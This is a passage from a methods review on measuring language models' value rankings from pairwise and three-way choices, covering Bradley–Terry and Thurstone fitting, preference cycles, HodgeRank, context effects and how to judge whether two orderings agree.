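With three or more options, the choices do determine the distribution of weights. Chidambaram and colleagues take this theorem from earlier work in economics by Fox and others. It requires four conditions:

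- Each choice set contains at least three options.
- The options' features vary continuously, over a range that includes zero for every option.
- The people's weights are independent of the features of the options they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, average squares and higher powers to determine it, which is true of a bell curve.

Triples can reveal opposing components that don't show up in pairs. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 16, 4 and 1 in one component and 1, 4 and 16 in the other, with equal weights. Every pair splits evenly, but B wins only 19% of triples, while A and C each win about 40%. If the model had no preference, pairs would also split evenly, but each option would win a third of triples.

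For a language model, a separate conversation takes the place of a separate person. The theorem is harder to apply to a list of nine values, because "honesty" and "loyalty" are fixed words with no features that the researcher can vary continuously. It would be easier to apply to actions if the researcher could vary, for example, the number of injuries an action prevents and the number of promises it breaks.

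Chidambaram and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulation with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice among phrases from a personality test. The researchers then grouped the choices and trained a separate language model for each group. The table shows how often the best of these models predicted each personality's choices.

| Personality | Trained on pairs | Trained on triples | Trained with the true groups known |
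|---|---|---|---|
| First of the opposites | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Second of the opposites | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third personality | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Triples helped with the two opposites, as the theory predicts, but the results were still far below those with known groups. Some of the improvement may also arise because a choice among three options carries more information than a choice between two.

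Many varied pairs from the same person can also reveal that person's weights, but the number of pairs has to grow with the number of features. With a language model, this would mean asking many questions in one conversation, where earlier answers can affect later ones. When Song and colleagues showed 12 models their ten most recent choices before each new question, the average number of sets that satisfied the mixture rule fell from 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30. Asking the model to rank all nine values in one answer avoids this problem, since all the comparisons come from the same ranking, but ranking nine values is a different task from choosing between two.

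### Rankings that change with the task

A language model can also have several rankings if its values are tested in several settings. Trhlik and colleagues gave five models the same pairwise choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and with no surrounding task. The models reasoned briefly before each answer and made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

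The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, such as life expectancy and how interesting their culture is. The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and trait, and 37% of these 300 comparisons showed a significant difference. The figure was also 37% for Llama 3.3 70B. For that model, paraphrasing the question produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5%. Since the significance threshold was 5%, temperature had no more effect than chance would produce.

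The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, money gained or owed, and animals saved. The overall rankings were very similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For example, seven of the outcomes were preventing one death in a particular world region. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above six of these in the school-essay setting, two in the video blog setting, and none in the other three settings.

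The overall correlation is high largely because the outcomes range so widely that almost any setting will rank nuclear war below receiving money. Among the outcomes about human life, the correlation between two of Qwen3-30B's settings fell to 0.42. A list of admirable values has no such extremes, so its ranking may shift more than that of the full list of 50 did.

The researchers also calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region the model values as much as one life in another. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.5 times the smallest. Some of that gap would appear by chance, because the five estimates are noisy and the ratio uses only the highest and lowest. Rates also become unstable when one outcome's utility is close to zero.

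Pooling answers from different settings can create Condorcet's cycle. If a model ranks honesty over safety over loyalty in news articles, safety over loyalty over honesty in school essays, and loyalty over honesty over safety in Reddit posts, then in the pooled answers honesty beats safety, safety beats loyalty and loyalty beats honesty, each two-thirds of the time. These rankings are labelled by setting, unlike the hidden components in the study by Chawla and colleagues, so the researcher can separate them by analysing each setting on its own. If a mixture fitted to the pooled answers has three components but each setting needs only one, the different rankings come from the differences between settings.

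In the experiment with 50 outcomes, only the Reddit post differed more from the other settings than the version with no task did. Leaving out the task therefore doesn't reveal an underlying ranking that the settings distort, and Trhlik and colleagues treat it as one more setting. They leave open whether the task changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants to read.

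## Combining choices into a preference graph and a ranking

A ranking of nine values may summarise 2,880 pairwise answers. A researcher usually turns the answers into a ranking in four steps, each of which discards some information.

| Step | What it produces | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Count the answers for each pair | 36 choice probabilities | The wording, order and labels of each question |
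| Draw an arrow from each pair's winner to its loser | A preference graph with 36 arrows | Margins and numbers of answers |
| Fit a score to each value | 9 scores | Cycles and anything else the fitted model can't express |
| Sort the scores | 1 ranking | The gaps between values |

A *preference graph* shows the values as points joined by these arrows. The researcher can keep the margins by labelling each arrow with its choice probability and number of answers, and most fitting methods use these figures rather than the arrows alone. There are about 69 billion ways to point the 36 arrows, and only 362,880 of them match a ranking. Fitting scores produces a ranking for the others too, so getting a ranking isn't evidence that the choices were consistent.

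### Utility Engineering

Much current practice comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues ranked 500 outcomes for each of 23 language models. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model about each selected pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have been expensive, so *adaptive sampling* selected 8,965 of them, about 7%. It starts by pairing each outcome with two others chosen at random and fitting a Thurstone model to the answers. It then adds up to 500 new pairs, favouring pairs whose outcomes have close fitted averages and few comparisons so far, and refits the model, repeating this step until the budget runs out. The final fit uses about 179,000 answers to estimate 1,000 numbers, an average and a spread for each outcome.

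The researchers checked the fit by using it to predict the majority choice in pairs they had drawn at random and held out. The table compares GPT-4o with a simulated chooser that answers at random.

| Measure | Random chooser | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the more popular outcome in a pair | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Share of triples that form a cycle | 33% | 2.5% |

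The first figure for the random chooser is above 50% because one side usually leads by chance in 20 coin flips. The random chooser's cycle rate is also above the 25% that coin flips should give, so the two cycle rates are safer to compare with each other than with rates from other studies. The study's text gives a cycle rate below 1% for the largest models, but its figure for GPT-4o works out to 2.5%.

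More capable models chose more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Across models, these scores correlated at 0.76 with held-out accuracy and at −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

They also found signs that the fitted utilities reflect more than answers to one type of question. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. In large models, simple linear functions of their internal activity predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did.

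The study's best-known results are exchange rates, such as GPT-4o valuing one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. To calculate them, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same slope a, then a utility gap of g between them gives an exchange rate of exp(g/a). When the slope is shallow, a small error in the utilities can therefore change the rate a lot.

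### Objections and replies

Critics objected that a forced choice may record a preference that doesn't exist. A person who found both outcomes absurd would still have to pick one, and the answer might be unrelated to what they would do in a real situation. The researchers replied that behavioural economists commonly use forced choices, and that the fitted model represents a lack of preference as indifference. Others added that arbitrary answers would not have produced such a consistent ranking. The critics accepted that the answers might be consistent, but doubted the same preferences would appear outside this question format.

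Mazeika and colleagues support their account of indifference with an example. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently took the money when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car when it fell to $1,000. The model's choices respond to the amount, but the example only places its point of indifference somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000.

Another objection was that the utilities describe a model's default persona in an otherwise empty conversation. The researchers agreed that a different persona changes the values. When a model imitated politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. With the default persona, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each kept similar utilities across seven languages, several wordings and labels, and long software-engineering logs. The researchers accepted that a model might adopt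 its user's views during a conversation, which these tests did not cover.

The paper notes that the question doesn't specify a starting state of the world. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure, so utilities are not strictly comparable across models.

Five later studies have together changed most parts of the procedure, but all of them still used pairs. The AI Values Dashboard uses a Bradley–Terry model and covers every pair, but asks each question only once in each order. Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers, Trhlik and colleagues placed the choices inside writing tasks, and Chawla and colleagues fitted several rankings to one language model. Ajayi and colleagues added better and worse versions of the original outcomes.

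### How a cycle disappears from the scores

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means adjusting the scores until each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose honesty beats safety 90% of the time, safety beats loyalty 90% of the time, and loyalty beats honesty 90% of the time. Each value wins 90% of its comparisons with one rival and 10% with the other, so it wins half of its comparisons overall if all three pairs have the same number of answers.

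Three equal scores match those totals exactly. A language model that picked every answer at random would get the same three scores, even though it had no preferences and the first model had strong ones.

A Thurstone model with unequal spreads can hide the cycle in another way. If loyalty has a very large spread, the model can reproduce honesty's 90% win rate against safety while predicting win rates of about 50% for both comparisons with loyalty. This fits the answers better than three equal scores do, but giving honesty or safety the large spread instead would fit equally well, so the resulting order is arbitrary.

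The scores can also depend on which pairs the researcher asks about most. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a Bradley–Terry fit finds the closest match to the choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Given enough data, these weights don't affect the result if the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices exactly, but they can change the order of the options if it doesn't.

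For example, suppose honesty beats safety 60% of the time, safety beats loyalty 90% of the time, and honesty beats loyalty 55% of the time. There is no cycle, and the pairwise order is honesty, safety, loyalty. The fitted order depends on how many answers the researcher collects about honesty and safety:

| Answers about honesty and safety, relative to each other pair | Fitted rate at which honesty beats safety |
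|---|---|
| Equal | 45% |
| 1.75 times as many | 50% |
| 10 times as many | 58% |

Safety comes first when every pair has the same number of answers, because it beats loyalty so easily, but honesty comes first when there are ten times as many answers comparing honesty with safety. Adaptive sampling collects more answers on some pairs by design, so a researcher who uses it should refit the model with equal weight on every measured pair and check whether the order changes.

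Pukdee and colleagues also show that accurate scores require fewer answers when margins are wide and the comparisons connect the options well. If no comparison links two groups of options, the data can't determine how the groups rank against each other.

### Splitting the choices into a ranking and a cycle

*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced HodgeRank, which keeps the information about cycles that a Bradley–Terry fit discards. HodgeRank can split the pairwise log-odds into a ranking part, made up of differences between scores, and a cyclic part, which no set of scores can explain. Ordinary least squares finds the scores that leave the smallest cyclic part.

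For three options with equally weighted comparisons, the calculation is short:

1. Add the three log-odds around the loop.
2. Divide the total by three to get the cyclic part of each comparison.
3. Subtract the cyclic part from each comparison's log-odds to get the ranking part.

In the loop of 90% preferences, every comparison has log-odds of ln 9, or 2.20. These sum to 6.59 around the loop, so the cyclic part of each comparison is a third of that, 2.20, and the ranking part is zero. For a model that is indifferent among all three options, both parts are zero. HodgeRank gives the options equal scores in both cases, but the cyclic part distinguishes the two.

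Most real data fall between these extremes. Suppose the first two preferences are still 90%, but loyalty beats honesty only 60% of the time:

| Comparison | Observed rate | Log-odds | Cyclic part | Ranking part | Rate from ranking part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over safety | 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 65% |
| Safety over loyalty | 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 65% |
| Loyalty over honesty | 60% | 0.41 | 1.60 | −1.19 | 23% |

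The scores rank honesty first, safety second and loyalty third. They imply that honesty beats loyalty 77% of the time, but in the data it does so only 40% of the time. The cyclic part makes up 78% of the sum of squared log-odds, which is a reason not to rely on the ranking.

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the unexplained part a "certificate of reliability", but sampling noise also contributes to it. If all the choices were coin flips, the cyclic share would average 33% with three options and 78% with nine. The share is higher with nine because there are 36 log-odds and the scores can account for only eight independent differences, which leaves 28 for the cyclic part. A researcher should therefore compare the observed share with the share in answers simulated from a consistent ranking, as in a test for cycles. The researcher must also adjust unanimous answers before the calculation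 because their log-odds are infinite.

When some pairs are missing, choices can be inconsistent without forming a cycle of three. For example, honesty may beat safety, safety beat loyalty, loyalty beat fairness and fairness beat honesty, while the researcher never compares honesty with loyalty or safety with fairness. Every set of three values is then missing a comparison, so a search for circular triads finds none. HodgeRank separates inconsistency within triangles of compared options from inconsistency that appears only in longer loops. The second kind can't occur if every pair has data.

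The paper calls the sum around three comparisons a "triplewise ranking", but it is still calculated from pairs, and no one is shown three options at once.

### Why accuracy can be high when close choices are inconsistent

A ranking can predict most pairwise choices correctly even if its order of closely ranked options is unreliable. Jiang and colleagues give the example of people who agree that caviar, foie gras and truffles are better than hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, but have no consistent order within either group, so a ranking of all six foods is valid only on a coarse scale.

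Randomly chosen pairs mostly test the coarse order of a model's preferences. Suppose a language model sorts 500 outcomes into six equal groups, always prefers the outcome from the better group, and picks either outcome with equal probability when both are in the same group. About 16% of random pairs come from the same group. A fitted ranking would correctly predict half of the choices in those pairs and all of the choices in the others, for an accuracy of about 92%. Only about 0.7% of random triples would form a cycle.

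The accuracy is almost the same as GPT-4o's, and the cycle rate is lower. Overall accuracy alone therefore can't rule out that GPT-4o has only six levels of preference. But its choices between money and a car suggest finer distinctions, as do the smooth curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to different quantities of the same good.

How the researchers selected pairs affects accuracy and the cycle count differently. Random held-out pairs include many easy comparisons, which raises accuracy. Adaptive sampling favours pairs with close outcomes, so a cycle count based on the sampled pairs would include more difficult comparisons than one based on random triples.

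A list of nine admirable values has fewer easy comparisons. If the values form three groups of three, a quarter of all pairs fall within a group. If choices within groups were coin flips, accuracy would be 87.5%. If each group instead formed a firm cycle, and the researcher held out one pair at a time, the fit would get every pair within a group wrong, because the other two preferences in the cycle imply the opposite result. Accuracy would still be 75%.

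The researcher can reveal the problem by reporting accuracy separately for close and distant pairs. The fit used to decide which pairs are close should exclude the answers being predicted. Otherwise, chance variation in those answers would affect which pairs count as close.

### Ranking everything against one baseline

A smaller design compares every option with the same baseline and ranks the options by how often they beat it. With nine values and honesty as the baseline, this needs only eight pairs instead of 36. But it can't detect inconsistency, because eight comparisons that all involve honesty contain no loops. A Bradley–Terry model can therefore fit any results from this design perfectly.

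Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much the choice of baseline changes a ranking. They studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges each chatbot's answers against those of a fixed baseline chatbot. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they used each of 20 chatbots in turn as the baseline and got 20 rankings. Only 20% of the chatbots had the same rank in all 20. On average, 61% of the chatbots had the same rank in any two of the rankings.

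GPT-4o and an earlier version of GPT-4-Turbo, for example, changed places depending on the baseline:

| Baseline | GPT-4o's win rate | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 72% |

Each won half of their direct comparisons. This kind of reversal can happen without a cycle, and Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates when they averaged the judge's verdicts over both answer orders. The rankings changed because the sizes of the margins were inconsistent. Noise probably contributed too, since one of the gaps in the table is a single percentage point and the benchmark has only 805 instructions.

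With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdicts formed a cycle on about 4% of individual instructions when at least one clear performance gap separated the three chatbots in a particular way, and on 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21–23% in every group, not far below the 25% expected from coin flips. The study attributes the cycles partly to the order in which the answers were shown and partly to the judge's reasoning. Its counts suggest that order played a part in nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. In the closest group, 67 of the 68 cycles included a verdict that changed with the order of the answers.

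Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of chatbots and fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Once they corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also propose a tournament that matches a new chatbot with opponents near its estimated rank, which gave nearly the same results with far fewer comparisons.

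For a list of nine values, comparing all 36 pairs is practical and removes the dependence on one baseline, but the choices can still be inconsistent. The Bradley–Terry scores average over these inconsistencies, and there is no human ranking we can use to check whether the resulting order of a model's values is correct.

### Deleting arrows to remove cycles

Some methods make the preference graph consistent before ranking the options. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose one called Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise (PGED). It builds a graph from each of several judge models, combines the graphs and then "denoises" the result until no cycles remain. In tests on ten benchmarks, a combination of small judges outperformed Qwen2-72B, a much larger judge.

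The method assumes that there is a true preference structure without cycles and that observed cycles are errors. Hu and colleagues prove that PGED can recover this structure. The assumption is reasonable when several judges assess the quality of the same answers, because they are all trying to measure the same thing.

Deleting an arrow to break a loop is harder to justify for a language model's values. If the 90% loop reflects how the model chooses, any deletion removes a real preference. Deleting the arrow from loyalty to honesty gives the order honesty, safety, loyalty. Deleting either of the other arrows gives a different order with equal support, so the data give no reason to prefer one deletion. If loyalty beats honesty only 60% of the time, that arrow is the natural one to delete, but the ranking still contradicts the model's majority choice between those two values.

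A graph that combines the preferences of several language models would describe the group's values, which might not match those of any one model. Even for a single model, combining answers can hide several different rankings.

A researcher who removes cycles should publish the original graph and identify the deleted arrows. The cleaned graph isn't evidence of consistency, because the method always produces a graph without cycles.

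### Turning triples into arrows

Researchers can add three-way choices to a preference graph by drawing an arrow from the chosen option to each unchosen one. If a language model picks honesty over safety and loyalty, they draw one arrow from honesty to safety and another from honesty to loyalty, but none between safety and loyalty.

This conversion is sound if choices follow the Luce model. Suppose the strengths are 0.5 for honesty, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for loyalty, and 100 three-way answers match these shares exactly:

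| Pair | Arrows in each direction | Share for the first value | Rate predicted for a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and safety | 50 and 30 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Honesty and loyalty | 50 and 20 | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Safety and loyalty | 30 and 20 | 60% | 60% |

The arrows reproduce the pairwise rates because the Luce model keeps the odds between two options the same in every choice set. Under a Thurstone model with equal spreads and independent draws, the arrows still favour the option that wins more often in pairs, but the margins can change. In the earlier example, where one option beats each of two equal rivals 80% of the time, the arrows from triples would put that rate at 81%.

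With a mixture of rankings, the arrows from triples can point the opposite way from those based on pairs. In the 15-part mixture described earlier, the pairwise order is B, C, A and the first-choice order is A, C, B. Suppose a researcher collects 15 answers to each pair and 30 to the triple, all in exactly the expected proportions, and then pools the arrows:

| Comparison | From pairs | From triples | Total |
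|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6–9 | 12–8 | 18–17 |
| B against C | 10–5 | 8–10 | 18–15 |
| C against A | 9–6 | 10–12 | 19–18 |

In the combined totals, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Neither the pairs nor the triples contain a cycle on their own, so combining them creates the cycle.

Even when pooling doesn't create a cycle, it hides context effects. In the earlier example, honesty beat loyalty 60–40 in pairs but trailed 35–45 once safety was an option. The pooled count is 95–85, which looks like a mild preference for honesty and doesn't show that adding safety changed the odds. If a different third option shifted the odds towards honesty, the two effects could cancel out.

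To prevent this, the researcher needs to record which choice set produced each arrow. They can then build one graph from pairs and another from triples, and can also separate the triples by their third option. Combining the graphs makes sense only after checking that the odds of choosing one option over another are similar across choice sets.

### Why two arrows are not two answers

The two arrows from a three-way choice come from one decision, so they are not independent evidence. If the model happens to pick honesty once, honesty gains a win over both safety and loyalty. When the three options are equally strong, an answer that names only the best one carries as much information as 1⅓ pairwise answers, but standard Bradley–Terry software would count it as two.

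The fitted scores are still correct on average in this case, but their standard errors are about 18% too small. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 11% of the time. Full rankings have the same problem, because each one produces three arrows but only as much information as 2⅓ pairwise answers.

The simplest solution is to fit the Luce model directly to the three-way answers, counting each answer once. A researcher who prefers to work with arrows can estimate the standard errors by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly resampling the original answers and refitting the scores. Each draw must select a whole answer with all its arrows, because drawing the arrows separately would treat them as independent again.

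### What a graph shows and what to publish

A graph can show which comparison makes a ranking uncertain. In the earlier example with five values, ranking by wins would suggest three clear levels: honesty, then safety and loyalty, then fairness and kindness. The graph shows that the four values below honesty form a loop, and that every cycle includes kindness's win over safety. The researcher should therefore repeat that comparison first. If kindness still beats safety in new answers, honesty remains first, but the order of the other four remains uncertain.

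If each arrow is labelled with its margin and number of answers, readers can also tell whether neighbouring values are nearly tied after hundreds of answers or the researcher has hardly compared them. A ranking alone doesn't show this difference. Missing arrows show which parts of the order depend on the fitted model instead of direct comparisons.

Anyone publishing a ranking should also provide:

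- **The individual answers**, with the choice set, order, labels, wording, temperature and model version for each, including refusals and unreadable replies.
- **The choice probabilities and numbers of answers** for every choice set, with pairs and triples kept separate.
- **The method for choosing comparisons**, and the ranking that results when every measured pair has equal weight.
- **The fitted scores and their standard errors**, and the range of ranks that each option takes when the researcher resamples the answers.
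- **The cyclic part of the log-odds**, compared with the amount expected from noise, and any cycles that reappeared in new answers.
- **Held-out accuracy for close and distant pairs**, because a single average can hide failures among close options.
- **Any arrows removed or answers combined**, with enough detail for someone else to rebuild the original graph.

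## Judging whether the two value orderings agree

A matched experiment produces one value ordering from pairs and another from triples. The two will rarely be identical, but two runs of the same format usually differ as well. The researcher therefore has to measure how much the pair and triple orderings differ and compare that with the difference expected from noise alone.

### Counting the pairs that change places

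The usual measure is *Kendall's rank correlation*, written τ, which Pokharel and colleagues used to compare repeated runs of one procedure. A pair of options is *concordant* if both orderings put the same one first, and *discordant* if they don't:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

Identical orderings score 1, exact opposites score −1, and unrelated orderings average 0.

Suppose pairwise elicitation gives the order A, B, C, D, E and triple-wise elicitation gives B, A, C, E, D. Five options form ten pairs, and the two orders disagree only on A–B and D–E, so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

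Two random orderings of five options score 0.6 or more 12% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the orderings are related. With nine values, random orderings reach 0.6 only about 1% of the time. But the researcher usually expects the orderings to be related, and wants to know whether they differ more than orderings from two runs of the same format would.

Many studies report *Spearman's rank correlation* instead, which depends on how many places each option moves. For the same two orderings it gives 0.8, so a Kendall figure from one study isn't comparable with a Spearman figure from another.

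τ alone also doesn't show which options moved. The order B, C, A, D, E has a τ of 0.6 with the original order too, but only because A fell past two options while the others kept their order. When one option falls past several others, the cause is more likely to be specific to that option, whereas scattered swaps between neighbours look more like noise. A report should therefore list the discordant pairs along with τ.

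### Agreement on the top option

Some uses of a value ordering depend only on the favourite, and τ is a poor guide to whether two orderings share one. The order A, B, C, D, E agrees with B, A, C, E, D on eight of ten pairs (τ = 0.6), although their favourites differ. Its τ with A, E, D, C, B is only −0.2, although both rank A first.

Zhao and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement by having models rank four answers to an exam question from best to worst, and then from worst to best. GPT-4o named the same favourite 85% of the time but gave the same full order only 45% of the time. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 73% and 34%. Two random orders would share a favourite 25% of the time and match completely 4% of the time. Exam questions have a correct answer, which helps keep the favourite stable, so a model's top value may be less stable than its favourite exam answer.

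Whether the two orderings rank the same value first can depend on a handful of answers. Resampling the answers shows how stable each top value is. If honesty ranks above safety in 55% of resamples of the pair answers, and safety ranks above honesty in 55% of resamples of the triple answers, the different top values are very weak evidence that the orderings disagree.

### Swaps that noise can't explain

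For each discordant pair, the researcher can estimate the gap between the two values' scores in each format and resample the answers to get a confidence interval for each gap. A swap counts only if the gap is significant in both formats. With 95% intervals, a pair that doesn't truly swap has at most a 2.5% chance of passing this test. Nine values form 36 pairs, so the test could still produce about one false swap, and collecting fresh answers is the best way to confirm any swap that appears.

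A small experiment will rarely find convincing swaps even when the orderings differ, so finding none doesn't prove that they agree. To show agreement on a pair, the researcher should decide in advance the largest shift in log-odds that wouldn't matter. A reasonable limit is 0.4, the log-odds of a 60–40 preference. The two formats agree on the pair if the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies between −0.4 and 0.4.

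Showing that the two formats agree on a pair of values takes more data than the nine-value design described earlier provides. With about 80 answers choosing one of the two options in each format, the interval extends 0.53 on either side of the estimate, so the test fails to show agreement even when the observed shift is exactly zero. If there is truly no shift, the researcher needs about 420 such answers in each format for an 80% chance of showing agreement. For most pairs, a smaller study will establish neither a swap nor agreement.

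### How repeatability limits agreement

Noisy scores can't correlate perfectly with anything, including a second set of scores from the same procedure. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the options. Researchers can estimate reliability by running the same format twice with fresh answers and correlating the two sets of scores.

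If the scores from pairs have a reliability of 0.90 and those from triples 0.84, the highest correlation to expect between them is

√(0.90 × 0.84) = 0.87

Because of noise, an observed correlation of 0.80 therefore understates how closely the two orderings agree. Dividing 0.80 by the ceiling of 0.87 gives 0.92, an estimate of the correlation without noise. Charles Spearman published this *correction for attenuation* in 1904.

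The ceiling on the correlation can be very low. Suppose the log-strengths of nine values have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a typical pair splits roughly 60–40. The reliability is about 0.9 with 40 answers per pair, but only about 0.3 with two answers per pair, one in each order. Two formats with a reliability of 0.3 would correlate at only about 0.3 even if the language model's preferences were the same in both.

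The correction depends on four assumptions:

- Each score is a true score plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the true score.
- The noise in one format is independent of the noise in the other. If honesty carries a favoured label in both formats, both of its scores rise together and the correlation comes out too high.
- The reliability figures describe scores based on as many answers as the comparison used. If the researcher instead splits the answers in half and correlates the halves, the result r is too low for the full set, and 2r/(1 + r) adjusts it. A correlation of 0.82 between halves becomes 0.90.
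- The correlation is the ordinary one between scores. The formula doesn't apply to Kendall's τ.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as noise. At temperature zero, repeating identical prompts gives a reliability near 1, so the correction changes almost nothing. If every run uses the same wording, the effect of that wording counts as part of the model's true preference. To make a claim about the model's values under any reasonable wording, the researcher needs to vary the wording between runs.

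The ceiling looks too high when it is estimated from runs that share answers. In a simulation with 30 items, Pokharel and colleagues drew two samples of comparisons and ranked the items from each. The τ between the two rankings rose from about 0.55 when each sample held 20% of the pairs to 1.0 when each held all of them. Both samples came from one fixed set of results, so at 100% they were the same data, whereas two fresh sets of noisy answers would still have differed.

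The same study shows why counting cycles can't replace repeating the run. In simulations with a coefficient of consistence of 0.5, the τ between independent runs was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100. It was higher with 100 items because each item took part in more comparisons.

A corrected correlation from nine values is also imprecise, and it can exceed 1. If the nine are a sample from a wider range of values, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from 0.29 to 0.96, before allowing for error in the reliabilities. If the researcher cares only about these nine values, the uncertainty comes from the answers alone, and resampling the answers gives the appropriate interval.

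When comparing orderings instead of scores, the researcher can check whether orderings from different formats agree less than orderings from the same format. Splitting each format's answers into four batches gives four orderings from pairs and four from triples. These eight orderings can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. If the format makes no difference, the real grouping will show the lowest agreement between groups about 3% of the time (1 in 35). Three batches per format allow only ten groupings, too few for a test at the 5% level. The test also requires batches that are about equally noisy in both formats, which is a reason to match the precision of pairs and triples when designing the experiment.

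### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Both orderings should use the same kind of summary, since majorities and average points can rank the same answers differently. If the two formats still disagree by more than each one's results vary when repeated, the pattern of the disagreement suggests where to look for the cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
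| Close neighbours swap, and different ones swap in each run | Noise | Collect fresh answers. Agreement between formats should be as high as agreement between runs of one format. |
| Preferences keep their direction but are weaker in one format | Position effects | Compare the answers order by order, with identical repeats as a baseline. The choice should follow the slot or label when the options move. |
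| Two similar values both rank lower in triples | Near-duplicates | Leave out the triples that contain both. The two values should recover their ranks. |
| Values that divide opinion rise in triples and compromise values fall | Several rankings | Ask for full rankings of the triples. The values that rose should often come last as well as first. |
| The preference between two values depends on the third | Context effect | After ruling out position effects, look for a value whose share rises when a third option joins the pair. Apart from noise, none of the other causes can produce that. |

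The researcher should check for noise and position effects first, because those checks can use answers already collected. Both checks are necessary. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models* (2025) separated position bias from uniform error in repeated comparisons of texts by six chatbots and found the two similar in size.

Near-duplicate values, such as honesty and truthfulness, probably have a modest effect on an ordering from triples. Honesty appears with truthfulness in only a quarter of the triples that contain it, whether the researcher uses one balanced set or all 84 triples. If each question listed all nine values, the two would always appear together and split their wins.

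A mixture of several rankings is the easiest cause to miss, because very different mixtures can give the same pairwise results. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six options, *a* to *f*, in which the alphabetically earlier option wins every pair by 60 to 40. Those results could come from a population with ten different rankings, or from one in which 60% of people rank the options alphabetically and 40% rank them in reverse.

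When people choose from *a*, *c* and *f*, *c* gets 40% of the choices in the varied population and none in the divided one. If a language model's answers followed the divided pattern, *c* would rank second of the three when options were compared in pairs and last when they were compared in triples. Full rankings would show why, because *f* would come last in 60% of them and first in the other 40%.

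The two orderings can disagree for more than one reason at once, so a researcher who finds a strong position effect should correct for it and compare the orderings again before testing for context effects.

### Evidence from other changes of format

No published study appears to have ordered a language model's values using both pairs and triples of the same options. Several studies have changed the question format in other ways, and they give some idea of how much the format can affect an ordering.

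The closest match is a quality check by Ajayi and colleagues on their ladders of better and worse outcomes. GPT-5.5 compared all 21 pairs from each seven-step ladder, with each pair shown in both orders, and separately ranked all seven steps in one answer. A ladder passed if at least 95% of the pairwise answers were correct and the ranking was perfect. At least 100 of the 146 ladders passed, so pairs and a longer list can give nearly the same order. But each ladder had one obvious correct order, which honesty, loyalty and safety don't have, and the ranking prompt included the property that varied and whether it was good or bad.

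*Do LLMs have stable preferences* used the same pairs of options throughout and changed only the answer format. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between 12 tasks, either in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. The study fitted a Bradley–Terry score for each task, with "do nothing" fixed at zero. Every task's score had the same sign in both formats, but the sizes sometimes differed by more than the bootstrap intervals allowed. The matching signs are weak evidence of agreement, because five of the tasks were plainly harmful, such as designing a lethal virus. Both models also often refused to choose between those five in free text, which left few answers for ordering them.

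#### Neutral answers

Mahajan and colleagues found that neutral answers could raise the match between a model's stated values and its choices in dilemmas, or eliminate it by leaving few decisive answers. Their 16 values form 120 pairs. If a model answers 90% of them neutrally, only 12 comparisons remain, which is too few to connect all 16 values because that takes at least 15.

The change of format also affected whether more capable models appeared to match their stated values better. Among the 16 models with capability scores, they did when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (rank correlation 0.58). The relationship was not significant when both parts forced a choice (−0.2) or when both allowed neutral answers (−0.04).

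Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting a model's own stated ranking in its system prompt. This often made the model's choices in the dilemmas match the ranking less closely, and did so consistently for the Claude models.

#### Ratings, choices and free text

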